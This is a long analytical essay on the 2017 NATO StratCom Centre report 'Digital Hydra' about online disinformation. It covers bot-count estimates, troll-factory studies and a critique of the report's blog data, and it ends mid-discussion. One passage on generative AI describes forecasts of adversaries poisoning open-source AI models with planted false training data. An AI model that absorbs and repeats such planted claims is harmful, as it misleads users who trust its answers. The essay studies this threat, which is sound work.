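# Digital Hydra: the 2017 NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence report on false information online

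## What is the Digital Hydra report, and why was it written?

*Digital Hydra: Security Implications of False Information Online* is a study by Nitin Agarwal, Kiran Kumar Bandeli and colleagues. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (NATO StratCom COE, or the Centre), a research and training body in Riga, published it in November 2017. *Digital Hydra* argues that modern disinformation works by quantity, with so many false stories appearing that refuting them one at a time achieves little. The title refers to the Lernaean Hydra, a monster in Greek myth that could grow two new heads for each one it lost.

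Giorgio Bertolin, a social scientist at the Centre, directed the project. He and Katerina Sedova, a project assistant there, wrote the chapter on social media, "Platforms: Geography, Culture, Language". Agarwal, a professor of information science at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, and Bandeli, a doctoral candidate in the same field, wrote "Blogs, Fake News, and Information Activities". Nora Biteniece, a software engineer at the Centre, wrote "Third-party Services and Fake News Media Sites", on the advertising and analytics code that lets outside companies record a website's visitors. Most of the rest consists of an introduction, a chapter of conclusions and recommendations, a glossary and twelve pages of endnotes. The catalogue record for NATO StratCom COE's *Digital Hydra* (2017) names no author for these parts. The outline in the introduction counts the introduction as Chapter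 1, but the printed headings start numbering at the chapter on platforms, so readers following up a reference by chapter number may turn to the wrong chapter.

*Digital Hydra* was written to find out whether the facts justify the alarm over "fake news", how false information affects the wider information environment, and whether it threatens the security of society. Earlier in 2017, Facebook had divided manipulation on its platform into targeted data collection, content creation and false amplification (coordinated activity by fake accounts). The report focuses on the first two, so its two data chapters deal with trackers and blogs. The Centre covered automated accounts in a separate series, *Robotrolling*.

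### The Centre and NATO

Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom founded the Centre. It began work in January 2014, the seven countries signed its founding memorandums on 1 July, and NATO accredited it on 1 September. The Centre says it is outside the NATO Command Structure and subordinate to no other NATO body, so it does not speak for NATO. The participating countries staff and fund it. According to NATO StratCom COE's *About us*, each country has one vote on the steering committee that approves the work programme and budget, and Latvia appoints the chair.

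By November 2017 the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden had joined the Centre's founding members. Finland and Sweden were not then in NATO, and the United States did not join the Centre until 2020, so the Centre's membership only partly overlapped with NATO's. The report's opening page carries disclaimers that it does not represent NATO's opinions or policies and that its authors write "in their private capacity".

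Strictly, neither the report nor the views in it were NATO's, but outsiders have tended to miss this. In October 2017 Bertolin presented the forthcoming report at AoIR 2017, a conference of internet researchers. The media scholar Axel Bruns published his notes on the talk as *NATO's View of 'Fake News' and Related Information Activities* (2017) and wrote that NATO was about to publish the report. The separation is only partial, however, because the Centre produced the study for NATO and its members, and many of the glossary's definitions come from NATO doctrine. The blog research also had grants from the US Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as well as from civilian funders.

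### The setting, 2014 to 2017

In the Centre's first year, Russia annexed Crimea and intervened in eastern Ukraine. On 5 September, in NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014), the allied leaders condemned the intervention and promised to prepare for "hybrid warfare", which they described as a closely integrated mix of open and covert military, paramilitary and civilian measures. They named better strategic communications as one of the remedies and welcomed the new Centre in the same paragraph. The declaration does not discuss false information separately, and the word "disinformation" appears in none of its 113 paragraphs.

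Two years later, in the *Warsaw Summit Communiqué* (2016), NATO leaders counted hybrid attacks among the threats to the alliance and listed Russia's destabilising actions, including the annexation of Crimea, short-notice military exercises, violations of allied airspace and "aggressive nuclear rhetoric". The list does not include propaganda or false stories. Jens Stoltenberg, who became NATO's Secretary General in October 2014, has been more direct. DVIDS, the US military's media service, quoted him as calling information "our best weapon" against "sophisticated disinformation and radicalization campaigns".

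At the Warsaw summit, NATO leaders also agreed to send four battalions of rotating troops to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, with the first in place from 2017 (NATO, 2016). NATO (2017) described the battalions as defensive and multinational and called the deployment Enhanced Forward Presence (eFP). The deployment gave the Centre a subject in its own region, and Biteniece later drew her sample of news sites from the discussion of eFP on Twitter.

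A quarrel over "fake news" then arose around the American presidential election of November 2016. The term spread so fast, Agarwal and colleagues observe, that people accused of spreading fake news began calling the accusations fake news. In September 2017, two months before the report came out, Facebook disclosed that inauthentic accounts and pages originating in Russia had bought advertisements on its platform, many of them about divisive issues such as race, immigration and gun rights. Digital Hydra says that the mainstream press had rarely discussed any of this as a security matter, in terms of "information activities". Some commentators doubted that there was much new to discuss, since people have always accused the media of spreading falsehoods, but Digital Hydra argues that the threat had changed in kind.

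### What the Centre had argued in 2016

The Centre had already covered much of this ground. NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media as a Tool of Hybrid Warfare*, published in May 2016, deals with social media as a weapon. Sanda Svetoka directed the project. The report is based on a scheme by Thomas Elkjer Nissen of the Royal Danish Defence College, who distinguished six military uses of social media: collecting intelligence, finding targets, cyber operations, command and control, defending one's own accounts, and influencing an audience. Only the last involves persuasion. In Libya, for example, people used Google Maps and mobile phones to map the regime's positions and passed them to NATO, which used the information for air strikes.

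The influence cases include a good example of a single false claim that another official could contradict with a count. In June 2014 Pavel Astakhov, Russia's children's ombudsman, announced on Instagram that more than 7,000 Ukrainian refugees had reached the Rostov region in 24 hours. Russian media repeated the figure, but the Rostov governor's office put the number at no more than 712.

NATO StratCom COE's 2016 report also described the conditions that *Digital Hydra* would stress a year later: anonymity, low cost, trust between contacts, and the decline of the traditional media as gatekeepers. Its list of techniques included sending thousands of similar messages at once ("Twitter-bombs") and saturating the information environment with coordinated blogs, posts and articles. But saturation was one technique among many, and the report gave as much attention to hacked accounts and to the Islamic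 State's chat groups. The two sides also differed in what they could do, since NATO doctrine, according to the report, does not provide for covert influence and allows psychological operations only within a military operation declared by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest decision-making body.

*Digital Hydra* took that one technique and treated it as the defining feature of the whole practice. It is also narrower than the 2016 report. NATO StratCom COE, introducing the next year's volume, called it a monograph on a single topic, disinformation. It draws on the earlier work (three of the eight tactics in its summary table cite Svetoka), and the 2016 report had itself drawn on commissioned studies of trolling in Latvia, persuasion in the Russia-Ukraine conflict and the Islamic State's networks. Its attention to the link between social media and outside websites was new. *Digital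 Hydra* suggested that this link might be the "Achilles' heel" of any strategy built on fake news, and used data on blogs and trackers to test the idea.

### Definitions

NATO had no official definition of disinformation or misinformation, so Agarwal and colleagues took both from the Oxford *Dictionary of Media and Communication*. It defines disinformation as the dissemination of false information "with the deliberate intent to deceive or mislead". Its definition of misinformation covers false information that people spread "either knowingly or unknowingly", so it includes all disinformation. To avoid confusion, the report uses misinformation only in its everyday sense of falsehood spread without intent to deceive, so that the two terms don't overlap, although its glossary still gives the wider definition.

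The English word "disinformation" is based on the Russian *dezinformatsiya*, which the KGB coined to sound French. The Soviet Encyclopedia gave it a false French etymology. The Russian term covered "false or otherwise misleading information", which includes true material arranged to mislead. The dictionary's definition excludes such material. That fits poorly with the table of tactics in *Digital Hydra*, which includes emotional content, because *Digital Hydra* acknowledges in a note that this content need not be false.

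Intent is harder to establish than falsehood, because an outsider can seldom observe it. Bertolin admitted at the October conference that attribution was difficult. According to Bruns's notes, he proposed that one may assume malicious intent where the spread of a particular false story benefits particular actors. This test is weak because a government can benefit from a rumour it had no part in, and Bertolin and Sedova themselves write that most creators of misleading content are after money.

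NATO uses the term "information activities" for actions designed to affect information or information systems. Any actor can perform them, and they include protective measures, but Digital Hydra mostly uses the term for what adversaries do. It defines "fake news" as news articles that are intentionally and verifiably false and could mislead readers, a working definition borrowed from the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow.

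### The Hydra comparison

Digital Hydra argues that disinformation has kept its strategic aims since the Soviet period but changed its tactics. Soviet "active measures" often sought to distort how foreign elites or mass audiences saw reality, and the people behind them prepared false stories with considerable care. Today quantity takes priority over quality. Agarwal and colleagues write that most false stories on social media are rudimentary, and that some are so improbable that the authorities are reluctant to answer them. Answering does not help much, because "one story may be discredited, but many more will appear."

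The introduction draws on psychology to explain how crude stories could do strategic damage. People tend to read new information as confirming what they already believe. They judge a statement more valid when they meet it repeatedly, and they examine it less carefully when the subject feels familiar or does not interest them. None of these effects depends on a well-made story, and even crude stories are easy to repeat.

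Digital Hydra makes two arguments against debunking. The first is that false stories are "easy to falsify, and even easier to create", so people refuting them fall behind however good their refutations are. The second concerns the audience. The report cites research in which corrections failed to change minds or even hardened them, and adds that the people who install fact-checking software are generally not the ones most vulnerable to propaganda. These arguments support each other, but they are separable. The number of false stories would still be a problem even if corrections worked perfectly on everyone who read them, while a propagandist would need only a few good stories if corrections never worked.

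*Digital Hydra* offers little evidence for the historical half of its thesis. It gives no source for the contrast between careful Soviet stories and careless modern ones, and no count of Soviet stories to compare with the number of modern ones. It also leaves a gap by setting aside false amplification, an obvious way of producing volume. The idea has lasted nonetheless. The January 2026 version of NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* says that what is new about recent hybrid attacks is their "speed, scale and intensity".

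Bertolin's conference talk states the thesis slightly differently. As Bruns recorded it, many actors, some controlled and some independent, have replaced a few dedicated propaganda departments and push particular stories in various ways. Bertolin also called disinformation more sophisticated than before, which is hard to reconcile with rudimentary stories unless the sophistication is in the delivery. Much of the talk supports that reading, since he described coordinated use of several media and messages that their makers tailor with data about users.

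The end of the myth is a less apt comparison for a multitude of sources. Heracles won by burning the stumps of the severed heads and crushing the one head that was mortal. *Digital Hydra* draws two lessons from this: that anyone fighting disinformation must think beyond single stories, and that a campaign across many channels has a single "backbone" which analysts can find. The second lesson may hold for a centrally directed campaign, but where independent actors repeat one another's stories for their own reasons, there may be no equivalent of the mortal head.

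## How does false information spread, in the report's account?

Agarwal and colleagues begin with the loss of gatekeepers, the people who take responsibility for what a newspaper or broadcaster publishes. Anyone can publish on social media without an editor. The authors quote the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco's complaint that the platforms give a voice to "legions of imbeciles", but they treat it as a provocation and accept that wider access to publishing has clear benefits. The drawback is that a false story can reach readers unchecked, often through someone they know.

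Social media users feel that they are among friends and that they control what they see, so they examine a story less carefully than they would in traditional media. Digital Hydra identifies confirmation bias, people's readiness to believe what suits them, as the underlying mechanism that lets false information flourish. Algorithms can strengthen this bias by offering users more of what they already post, which produces an "echo chamber", and repetition adds to the effect.

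*Digital Hydra* cites psychological studies on repetition and familiarity that date from 1987 to 2011, one of which deals with consumer decisions. They fit the Hydra thesis less well than they first appear to. Repeated exposure to one statement makes that statement feel true, but the Hydra's heads are different stories. A reader who sees fifty stories once each encounters no repetition unless the stories share an underlying claim. Confirmation bias explains how a falsehood spreads better than it explains how people change their minds, because people who accept a story because it suits them needed little persuading.

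### Tactics and types of platform

*Digital Hydra* contains a table that matches eight tactics with kinds of platform. The table distinguishes friendship-based networks such as Facebook and VK, where contacts are mutual, from follower-based networks such as Twitter (now X), where users can follow accounts that do not follow them back. Four of its rows give the idea:

| Tactic | Platforms | Desired outcome |
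|---|---|---|
| Targeted data collection | Friendship-based | Obtain non-public information about selected people in order to expose it |
| Creating and spreading false content | Both | Put chosen narratives into public discussion, confuse people, possibly achieve reflexive control |
| Saturating the information environment | Mainly follower-based | Silence particular discussions, confuse people, divert attention |
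| False amplification | Mainly follower-based | Increase the reach and apparent credibility of chosen content |

Reflexive control means giving opponents specially prepared information so that they voluntarily make the decision the sender wants.

Matching tactics to types of network makes sense if friendship-based networks offer more personal information and trust, while follower-based networks offer more visibility among strangers. The report gives no figures for how often each tactic occurs on each type of network, but a later experiment supports part of the scheme. In *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges*, the Centre's next volume, Bay, Bertolin and colleagues (2019) describe how researchers played the adversary during a military exercise in an allied country. The researchers used Facebook to identify soldiers and map their connections, but found nothing useful on Twitter. They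 also imitated the armed forces' official page on Facebook, although the 2017 table places impersonating organisations mainly on follower-based networks. Facebook suspended the fake page within two hours.

### The platforms compared

Bertolin and Sedova write that Facebook users tend to assume a contact who shares a story is vouching for it, even if the contact never checked it. They think the greatest impact comes from viral stories that people come across by chance, because a contact has shared them or an algorithm has promoted them. A page can also gather subscribers with neutral content and introduce disinformation later. Researchers could observe little of this because they could monitor only public pages and groups.

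Twitter matters for political manipulation because so many journalists and politicians use it. Manipulators can push an idea into the trending topics, or suppress a discussion by taking over or flooding its hashtag. The short format helps them because an assertion without a source looks normal in a tweet. Bertolin and Sedova give an example from the 2017 diplomatic crisis over Qatar. Hashtags calling for a break with Qatar started in Kuwait and spread fast, while the hashtag defending Qatar grew gradually. Researchers saw the difference as a sign of bots and advance preparation, but a popular cause can also produce a sudden peak.

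YouTube supplies stories to the other platforms. Opponents of vaccination were already using it in 2007, two years after its launch. A video that begins there can pass through Facebook to a newspaper's website and then to Twitter and Reddit. This account conflicts with the conclusions of *Digital Hydra*, which treat social media as a channel for narratives that originate elsewhere. Hostile narratives can also develop among receptive people on small "alternative" platforms before moving to larger networks. Gab, one of the most successful of these platforms, had little more than 180,000 users in mid-2017.

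The longest discussion concerns RuNet, the Russian-speaking internet. The social network VK had 90 million monthly users, and its detailed profiles and search function made it easy to find people by place or interest. Towns had local groups where thousands of participants exchanged photographs and eyewitness accounts. Weak privacy settings made narrow targeting possible, and lax registration made VK the cheapest platform on which to create bots. Local and military groups spread false accounts of the downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, but because VK was so open, they also helped open-source researchers trace those responsible.

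Later figures give mixed support to the description of VK as a home for bots. NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2019) reports that bots made up 17% of VK users posting about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland, compared with 34% on Russian-language Twitter. But groups and pages also posted heavily on VK, and only 14% of its public messages on the subject came from recognisably human accounts.

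Bertolin and Sedova consider ownership more important than any technical feature. Alisher Usmanov, whom they describe as a close Kremlin ally, owned Mail.ru, the parent of Odnoklassniki and Moi Mir. Other Kremlin allies took over VK after its founder, Pavel Durov, sold his shares. RuNet therefore has gatekeepers who answer to the state, and disinformation may flourish there because of them, whereas the introduction attributes its spread on social media in general to a lack of gatekeepers.

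### Who spreads it

Agarwal and colleagues trace the Russian state's methods to domestic politics. Around 2010, pro-government trolls from youth groups such as Nashi began commenting on opposition blogs and reposting official messages. Readers of these blogs expected evidence, so the trolls fabricated detailed, believable proof. Nashi's leaders also wanted professionally made images and videos that could go viral. In Ukraine after 2014, the most successful false stories used emotional pictures of unrelated events. These examples seem to conflict with the claim that quantity has replaced quality.

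Daesh (the Islamic State) relied on emotional content and one-sided stories about a utopian caliphate, which it aimed at young people who wanted respect. Other actors were commercial, including companies such as Dr Followers and CoolSouk, which sold popularity on social media in the Middle East and North Africa. Most creators of misleading content were trying to make money. In April 2017 YouTube began requiring channels to reach 10,000 views before they could earn revenue. That could discourage someone working for advertising money but would do little to deter a state-funded channel.

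Fake engagement was still for sale in 2025, when the NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence again tested the market by buying it on seven platforms for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). According to the Centre's announcement, reproduced in Small Wars Journal, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts generated over 100,000 interactions with limited detection. Because anyone can buy fake engagement, finding it does not by itself reveal who is behind a campaign.

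### How many accounts are bots?

Bertolin and Sedova write that up to 15% of all Twitter users are automated scripts that mimic human behaviour. The figure comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), by Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, who studied only active accounts with English-language profiles. They scored about 14 million of these accounts using 1,150 features, such as posting times and retweeting patterns. Models trained on older bots gave an automated share of 9%, while models trained on newer, hand-labelled accounts gave a share as high as 15%. The main groups of bots were spammers, self-promoters and accounts that automatically posted content from other applications, so most of them may have had nothing to do with disinformation.

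The detector also misclassified 15% of the humans in the labelled data as bots. At that error rate, it would report that 15% of Twitter accounts were bots even if none were. The error rate across Twitter was probably lower, because the hand-labelled sample contained a disproportionate number of ambiguous accounts. But Varol and colleagues thought that sophisticated bots might have fooled the people doing the labelling, in which case even 15% would be too low an estimate of the share of bots.

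Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, object to the method itself. Botometer, the successor to that detector, has to combine an account's features with an assumption about how common bots are. In their notation, where *x* stands for the features, an optimal classifier chooses "bot" when

p(Bot) × p(x | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) × p(x | Human).

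But p(Bot), the proportion of accounts that are bots, is what researchers want to measure. If they assume more bots, or lower the score at which an account counts as one, they find more bots. One of Botometer's scores assumed that 15% of accounts were bots, a figure from an earlier version of the same tool.

They also checked flagged accounts by hand. Using the threshold from an earlier study, Botometer classified 51.8% of the followers of German political parties as bots. They found no social bots, meaning automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion, in a systematic sample of 109 of these or among the other flagged accounts they checked. In April 2018 the tool had misclassified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, had also found its scores imprecise,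 especially in a different language.

This does not prove that malicious bots are rare. Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts that Botometer had flagged, so they could not tell how many bots it had missed. In a separate test, Botometer misclassified 60.7% of the known bots from one collection as humans. *Social Bots* (2023) maintains that bots remain prevalent and keep changing their tactics to escape detection. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread* (2024) finds them deeply involved in spreading information and amplifying echo chambers, although it also uses partly automated labels.

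Bertolin and Sedova also report that nearly 70% of Russian-language Twitter accounts posting about NATO in Poland and the Baltic states were automated. The figure comes from NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling* (2017), which covered March to August of that year and included about 2,900 users who wrote in Russian. The Centre counted media outlets that automatically posted links to their own stories as bots. It found no large, coordinated bot campaigns and described the vast majority of bot activity as "apolitical spam". *Digital Hydra* leaves out these qualifications and adds that such networks can considerably boost the reach of disinformation.

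NATO StratCom COE's *Robotrolling 2017/2* (2017) gave a more relevant estimate, that political actors' bots produced 5–15% of activity about NATO's presence in Latvia and Estonia between March and July. The overall proportion of Russian-language accounts that were automated was already down to 60% for August to October 2017. It fell to 42% in the following quarter, according to *Robotrolling* (2018), as fake profiles run by humans partly replaced them. The Centre credited Twitter's enforcement for part of the decline. The figure was 38% by the second *Robotrolling* issue of 2018, although the Centre had adopted a more detailed classification.

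The decline did not last. StopFake, a fact-checking organisation, later reported that bots' share of Russian-language messages had risen from 47% in an earlier quarter. It also reported the Centre's finding that inauthentic accounts systematically amplified pro-Kremlin coverage of military exercises. This finding is better evidence of political use than a count of automated accounts because it links the activity to particular content.

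### What happened when Ukraine banned VK

Ukraine's ban on VK in May 2017 let researchers study what happens when a state blocks a social network. For the volume by Bay and colleagues, Anton Dek, Kateryna Kononova and Tetiana Marchenko examined 315,697 active Ukrainian profiles from May 2016 to June 2018, comparing government-controlled areas with Crimea and the parts of Donetsk and Luhansk where Ukraine could not enforce the ban. VK's audience in Ukraine fell by a factor of 3.2. Users with few contacts were more likely to leave, and those who stayed had more friends on average and followed more groups.

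The remaining discussion became more one-sided. Pro-Russian propaganda rose from 25.6% to 31.8% of ideological posts, and a cluster of pro-Ukrainian posts present before the ban was missing from the later sample. Only eight of the 39 pro-Ukrainian groups the researchers followed were still active. The researchers attributed the change to the departure of law-abiding, pro-Ukrainian users, which left the others in a stronger echo chamber.

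Propaganda increased only as a share of posts. Total traffic fell by about two-thirds, while ideological posts grew from 36% to 52% of the total, which implies that the number of pro-Russian posts fell by roughly half. The ban therefore reduced the supply of propaganda to the general public but concentrated it among the people who remained. Whether that was a net benefit depends on how many of them were already committed, and on what the people who left read instead.

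### The Internet Research Agency

In the same 2019 volume, John Gallacher and Rolf Fredheim studied the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian "troll factory" whose staff ran fake accounts. Their data consisted of almost three million tweets, about 16,000 Reddit posts, 6,000 Facebook posts and 200 Instagram posts from 2015 to 2018. The platforms had attributed the accounts to the agency using information that outsiders could not check. The same divisive topics appeared in English on all four platforms, which supports the claim in *Digital Hydra* that a campaign crosses from one platform to another.

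The 2017 account was least accurate about Instagram. Bertolin and Sedova had concluded that political manipulation was "not yet an issue" there because Instagram's rules concentrated on commercial spam, but a platform's rules are weak evidence of how people misuse it. The IRA's Instagram posts dealt with gun control, religion, gay and transgender rights and other social issues, and activity increased over the period. The sample shows that a campaign existed but is too small to show how large it was.

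Gallacher and Fredheim also found that after terrorist attacks and protests in the West, the accounts first shared news of the event and then expressed sympathy. Next they connected the event with divisive subjects such as immigration, and finally they spread conspiracy theories. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, for example, they moved from reports of the deaths to prayers for the city, then to attacks on Muslims and President Obama, and later to claims about police failures.

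The agency distributed material in bulk to domestic audiences and tailored its work more to foreign ones. About 90% of its Russian-language tweets contained external links, mostly promoting state-media material, compared with 64% of its English-language tweets. The English-language accounts used more hashtags, addressed other users more often and were more likely to specialise in one topic. Much of the English material did not need to be false, since news of a real attack or a sincere-sounding opinion could start an argument equally well.

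### Does exposure change beliefs?

Estimates suggest that at least 126 million people may have seen the IRA's Facebook posts and that 1.4 million Twitter users were exposed to its tweets. Bay and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers do not show whether the posts worked. Twitter data can show that someone replied to or shared a message, but not what that person believed before and after seeing it.

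The argument for an effect relies on the social identity model of deindividuation effects, a theory from social psychology. Online, people often know little about one another as individuals, while flags, slogans and usernames make group membership obvious. According to the model, this encourages them to follow their group's norms and to see opponents as stereotypes. The IRA's accounts brought opposing groups into hostile contact, for instance by putting #blacklivesmatter and #alllivesmatter in the same tweet. Gallacher and Fredheim argue that such encounters can polarise people even when nobody adopts a new factual belief.

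*Digital Hydra* uses people's biases to explain the spread of false stories, but the same biases are a reason for caution about propaganda's influence. If people mainly accept and share what suits them, many of those who see propaganda already agree with it, so it may persuade few people even when its audience is large. Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that Botometer-based research into the influence of bots has studied false positives, which would mean that researchers attributed ordinary people's activity to manipulators. Neither objection rules out an effect. To establish one, researchers would need to follow the beliefs of people who saw the material and compare them with those of similar people who did not.

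### Quantity and quality after generative AI

The choice between quantity and quality depended on the cost of human work, much of which generative AI has removed. The Soufan Center (2026) describes how operators can mass-produce stylistic variations of one narrative, distribute them through bots and monitor which versions perform best. The variations also address the weakness in the argument from repetition, because readers can encounter the same claim many times in different stories.

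The Centre's own work has moved in this direction. *Hijacking Reality* (2024), one of its Virtual Manipulation Briefs, covers the growing role of generative AI in Russian propaganda, and *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) covers AI-powered disinformation machines. When it announced the 2025 experiment, the Centre said that AI-enabled bots were blending into real conversations instead of behaving like obvious spam. But low cost still matters. The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, discusses China's use of AI in information manipulation under the heading "Cheap and Fast".

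In *The NextGen Information Environment*, which draws on expert meetings that the Centre held during 2025, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (2026) expect AI systems to test messages on digital replicas of a population before any human sees them. They also describe adversaries poisoning Western open-source AI models by planting false data where developers will collect it for training. Some of this content would be meant to influence people without their reading it, by changing the answers they later receive from a model they trust.

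Much of this is forecast, and the authors don't claim to be certain about it. If they are right about poisoning, though, crude material could become useful again as training data. Even if a badly written page convinced no one, a model could restate its claim in fluent prose. Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili also think that AI systems could become the most trusted sources where people doubt human authorship. A false claim repeated by such a system would benefit from that trust, and its sender would no longer need the reader's friends to pass it on.

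## What did the report's own data show?

Agarwal and colleagues took most of their account of social media from other people's research. Their own data come from the two studies of blogs and trackers. In both, they found patterns that look suspicious, but ordinary websites can produce many of them too.

### Where the blogs came from

For the blog study, the researchers used crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their contents, and stored the results in a database called Blogtrackers. They combined four datasets:

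| Dataset | Blogs | Bloggers | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news dataset from Kaggle | 244 | 2,236 | 12,999 |
| Blogs from Melissa Zimdars's list | 37 | 971 | 96,056 |
| Disinformation about the Baltic states | 21 | 728 | 16,667 |
| Disinformation about NATO exercises | 70 | 3,641 | 71,218 |
| Total | 372 | 7,576 | 196,940 |

The totals are simple sums of the datasets, so a blog that appeared in two of them would count twice. The Kaggle set supplies about two-thirds of the blogs but less than 7% of the posts, while Zimdars's 37 blogs supply almost half the posts.

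These two datasets may well come from the same list. According to *Getting Real About Fake News* on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, the posts cover 30 days and come from 244 sites flagged by B.S. Detector, a browser extension that warns users about unreliable sources. Zimdars, a professor at Merrimack College, headed OpenSources, a public list of websites with labels such as "fake", "satire" and "conspiracy". Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, writes that B.S. Detector used OpenSources and that the extension's decisions produced the Kaggle dataset. In the extension's documentation, Self Agency's *B.S. Detector*, the developers also write that they take their data from OpenSources and no longer keep their own list.

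The timing makes this less certain. B.S. Detector had its own list at first, which its creator, Daniel Sieradski, described in an interview quoted by Sophos as compiled "from various sources around the web". Naked Capitalism (2016), a blog that was in a legal dispute with Sieradski after the extension flagged it, quoted a similar explanation. By 12 December 2016, the journalist Adam Klasfeld (2016), in *B.S. Detector*, was criticising a rating method designed by Zimdars. But the Kaggle posts seem to date from around the November election, when the extension may still have relied on its first list. The datasets could still overlap, because Zimdars also drew on other people's lists. Agarwal and colleagues do not say how many blogs appear in both.

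They describe all 196,940 posts as "riddled with false and misleading information", but in these two datasets the labels apply to whole sites. Zimdars's list, in *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical "News" Sources*, includes satire, political bias and clickbait, and she noted there that the content of clickbait sites is typically verifiable. The Kaggle dataset's compiler labelled any unlabelled site "bs" and warned users not to treat the labels as the truth. *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) notes that human experts had not properly validated the labels. B.S. Detector had also flagged Truthout, Truthdig and Shadowproof, which Klasfeld considered legitimate news sites, and Sieradski apologised for including them. Some of the posts in the blog study are therefore probably accurate, though nobody has established how many.

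### Eight warning signs

Agarwal and colleagues offer eight checks for spotting a misleading blog. They suggest looking for real contact details, reading past the headline, inspecting the web address and images, consulting fact-checkers, searching for copies of the story elsewhere, finding out whether it reuses old material, being wary of disturbing content, and looking at the likes and comments. One of their examples is abcnews.com.co, which was not connected to ABC News. Its contact link led to cnn.com.de, an imitation of CNN's website that displayed a message thanking readers for contacting "Carla's Nice Nunnery (CNN)".

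To test the checks, the researchers chose 96 misleading blogs at random and asked participants to rate how well each check worked on them as low, medium or high. Participants rated searching for copies of the story on other sites highest, followed by using fact-checking websites. The researchers do not say how many people took part, who they were or how many of them rated each blog.

The larger problem is that the sample contained no reliable blogs, so the survey could measure how often a check caught an unreliable blog but not how often it would wrongly flag a reliable one. A check that flagged every website would have scored perfectly. This objection applies especially to the highest-scoring check, because newspapers reprint agency reports and almost every publisher promotes its stories on several platforms.

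Fact-checking sites have a different weakness as a test, because participants checking blogs from Zimdars's list may have been consulting the same sources used to put those blogs on it. One step in the OpenSources method is to search for a site's name and see whether Snopes, FactCheck.org or a similar organisation has written about it.

Przybyła later ran a test that did include reliable sites. He collected 103,219 pages, about half from 205 sites that fact-checkers at PolitiFact had labelled as fake or impostor news, and the rest from 18 widely trusted news outlets. A program that used word frequencies classified 99% of pages correctly when it had been trained on other pages from the same sites, but only 71% when the sites were new to it, because it had largely learned to recognise particular websites. A program that used only writing style classified 81% of pages from unfamiliar sites correctly.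 It relied on sensational and emotional vocabulary, which gives some support to the advice about disturbing stories. But an error rate of about one page in five is high, and because all the reliable pages came from large professional newsrooms, the program may partly have separated professional writing from amateur writing.

### Posts that nobody liked

In the Kaggle dataset, 12,468 of the 12,999 posts (96%) had no likes, and 12,304 (95%) had no replies. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the posts were meant to reach and mislead many people, with little discussion on the sites themselves. But the figures are equally consistent with hardly anyone having read the posts.

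They could also reflect missing data. The company Webhose collected the posts with a crawler, and Kaggle does not explain how the crawler counted likes. If it entered a zero whenever it could not read a counter, or ignored activity on Facebook, a popular story could appear to have no likes. A screenshot in the blog chapter shows Facebook posts about a single story with 327 and 286 shares, so readers did respond away from the original page. The Kaggle data include a column for shares, which might help to distinguish broadcasting from failure, but the chapter does not report those figures. Like counts from the same crawler for ordinary news articles would also help, but the dataset contains no reliable sites.

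The researchers looked more closely at two posts from the website 21st Century Wire, both from September 2016. They present a post about a Syrian boy as one that circulated and a post entitled "EU NATO Commit Adultery, Prince Charles Saudi Trade & More" as one that got little attention. Neither had a large audience. The Syrian post had 65 comments on the site and 19 retweets, while the EU NATO post had no comments and one retweet. On Facebook, however, the EU NATO post did better, with 27 reactions and 11 shares compared with 6 reactions and 2 shares. Several groups had posted the Syrian story, whereas 21st Century Wire itself made all 11 shares of the EU NATO post.

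### Mixed-media and cross-media campaigns

In a mixed-media campaign, one narrative appears in varied forms on many sites, with no central source. *Digital Hydra* gives the example of an article from early 2014 that accused Western powers of preparing a new intervention in Libya. The researchers found it on Facebook, Twitter, Global Research, workers.org, oroom.org and the Romanian site hotnews.ro.

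The screenshots suggest that this article did have a central source. It appeared on workers.org on 29 January, and the copy on Global Research, dated 1 February, credits workers.org. Much of the wording is identical. This looks like a political article that sympathetic readers and websites copied, as often happens. To show that the story was false, the researchers cite only its listing as a conspiracy theory on B.S. Detector's website. The extension checks links against a list of domains, so it does not assess individual stories.

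A cross-media campaign has a central host, such as a blog or a YouTube channel, and other platforms carry links to it. The report's example is a June 2015 story headlined "US Will Provide Weapons For NATO Commandos to Attack Ukrainian Separatists". The story quoted a real announcement that the United States would contribute weapons, aircraft and commandos to NATO's rapid reaction force, but the quoted announcement did not give attacking Ukrainian separatists as the force's purpose.

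Agarwal and colleagues identify Global Research as the host of a post that spread to Twitter, Pinterest and Facebook. But Global Research published its copy on 23 June and credited Infowars, an American conspiracy site that had run the story on 22 June. The tweets in the screenshot also date from 22 June, so they cannot have linked to the Global Research copy. The pattern of one host and many links is real, but the researchers named the wrong host. The mistake is awkward because the report tells analysts to look for the "backbone" of a campaign.

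*Digital Hydra* also concludes that narratives begin on blogs and reach social media afterwards. The method could hardly have shown anything else, because the researchers started with blog posts and then searched other platforms for them. A rumour that began on Facebook and never reached a blog would not have entered the data.

### The 21 connected blogs

Agarwal and colleagues extracted 2,321 hyperlinks from the 21 blogs about the Baltic states and drew a network showing which blogs had used which links. Five blogs stood out for their many links and for links that no other blog shared. The ten most shared links each appeared on only a few blogs, and most led to Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian web addresses.

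The researchers then simplified the network by removing the links as separate points and directly connecting any two blogs that had a link in common. Every blog was connected to every other. The researchers took this to suggest that all the blogs shared the same hyperlinks, and to confirm "intensive campaign coordination". In the caption they call it a massively coordinated information campaign, although they add in the text that further work would have to establish whether one person or group controlled the blogs.

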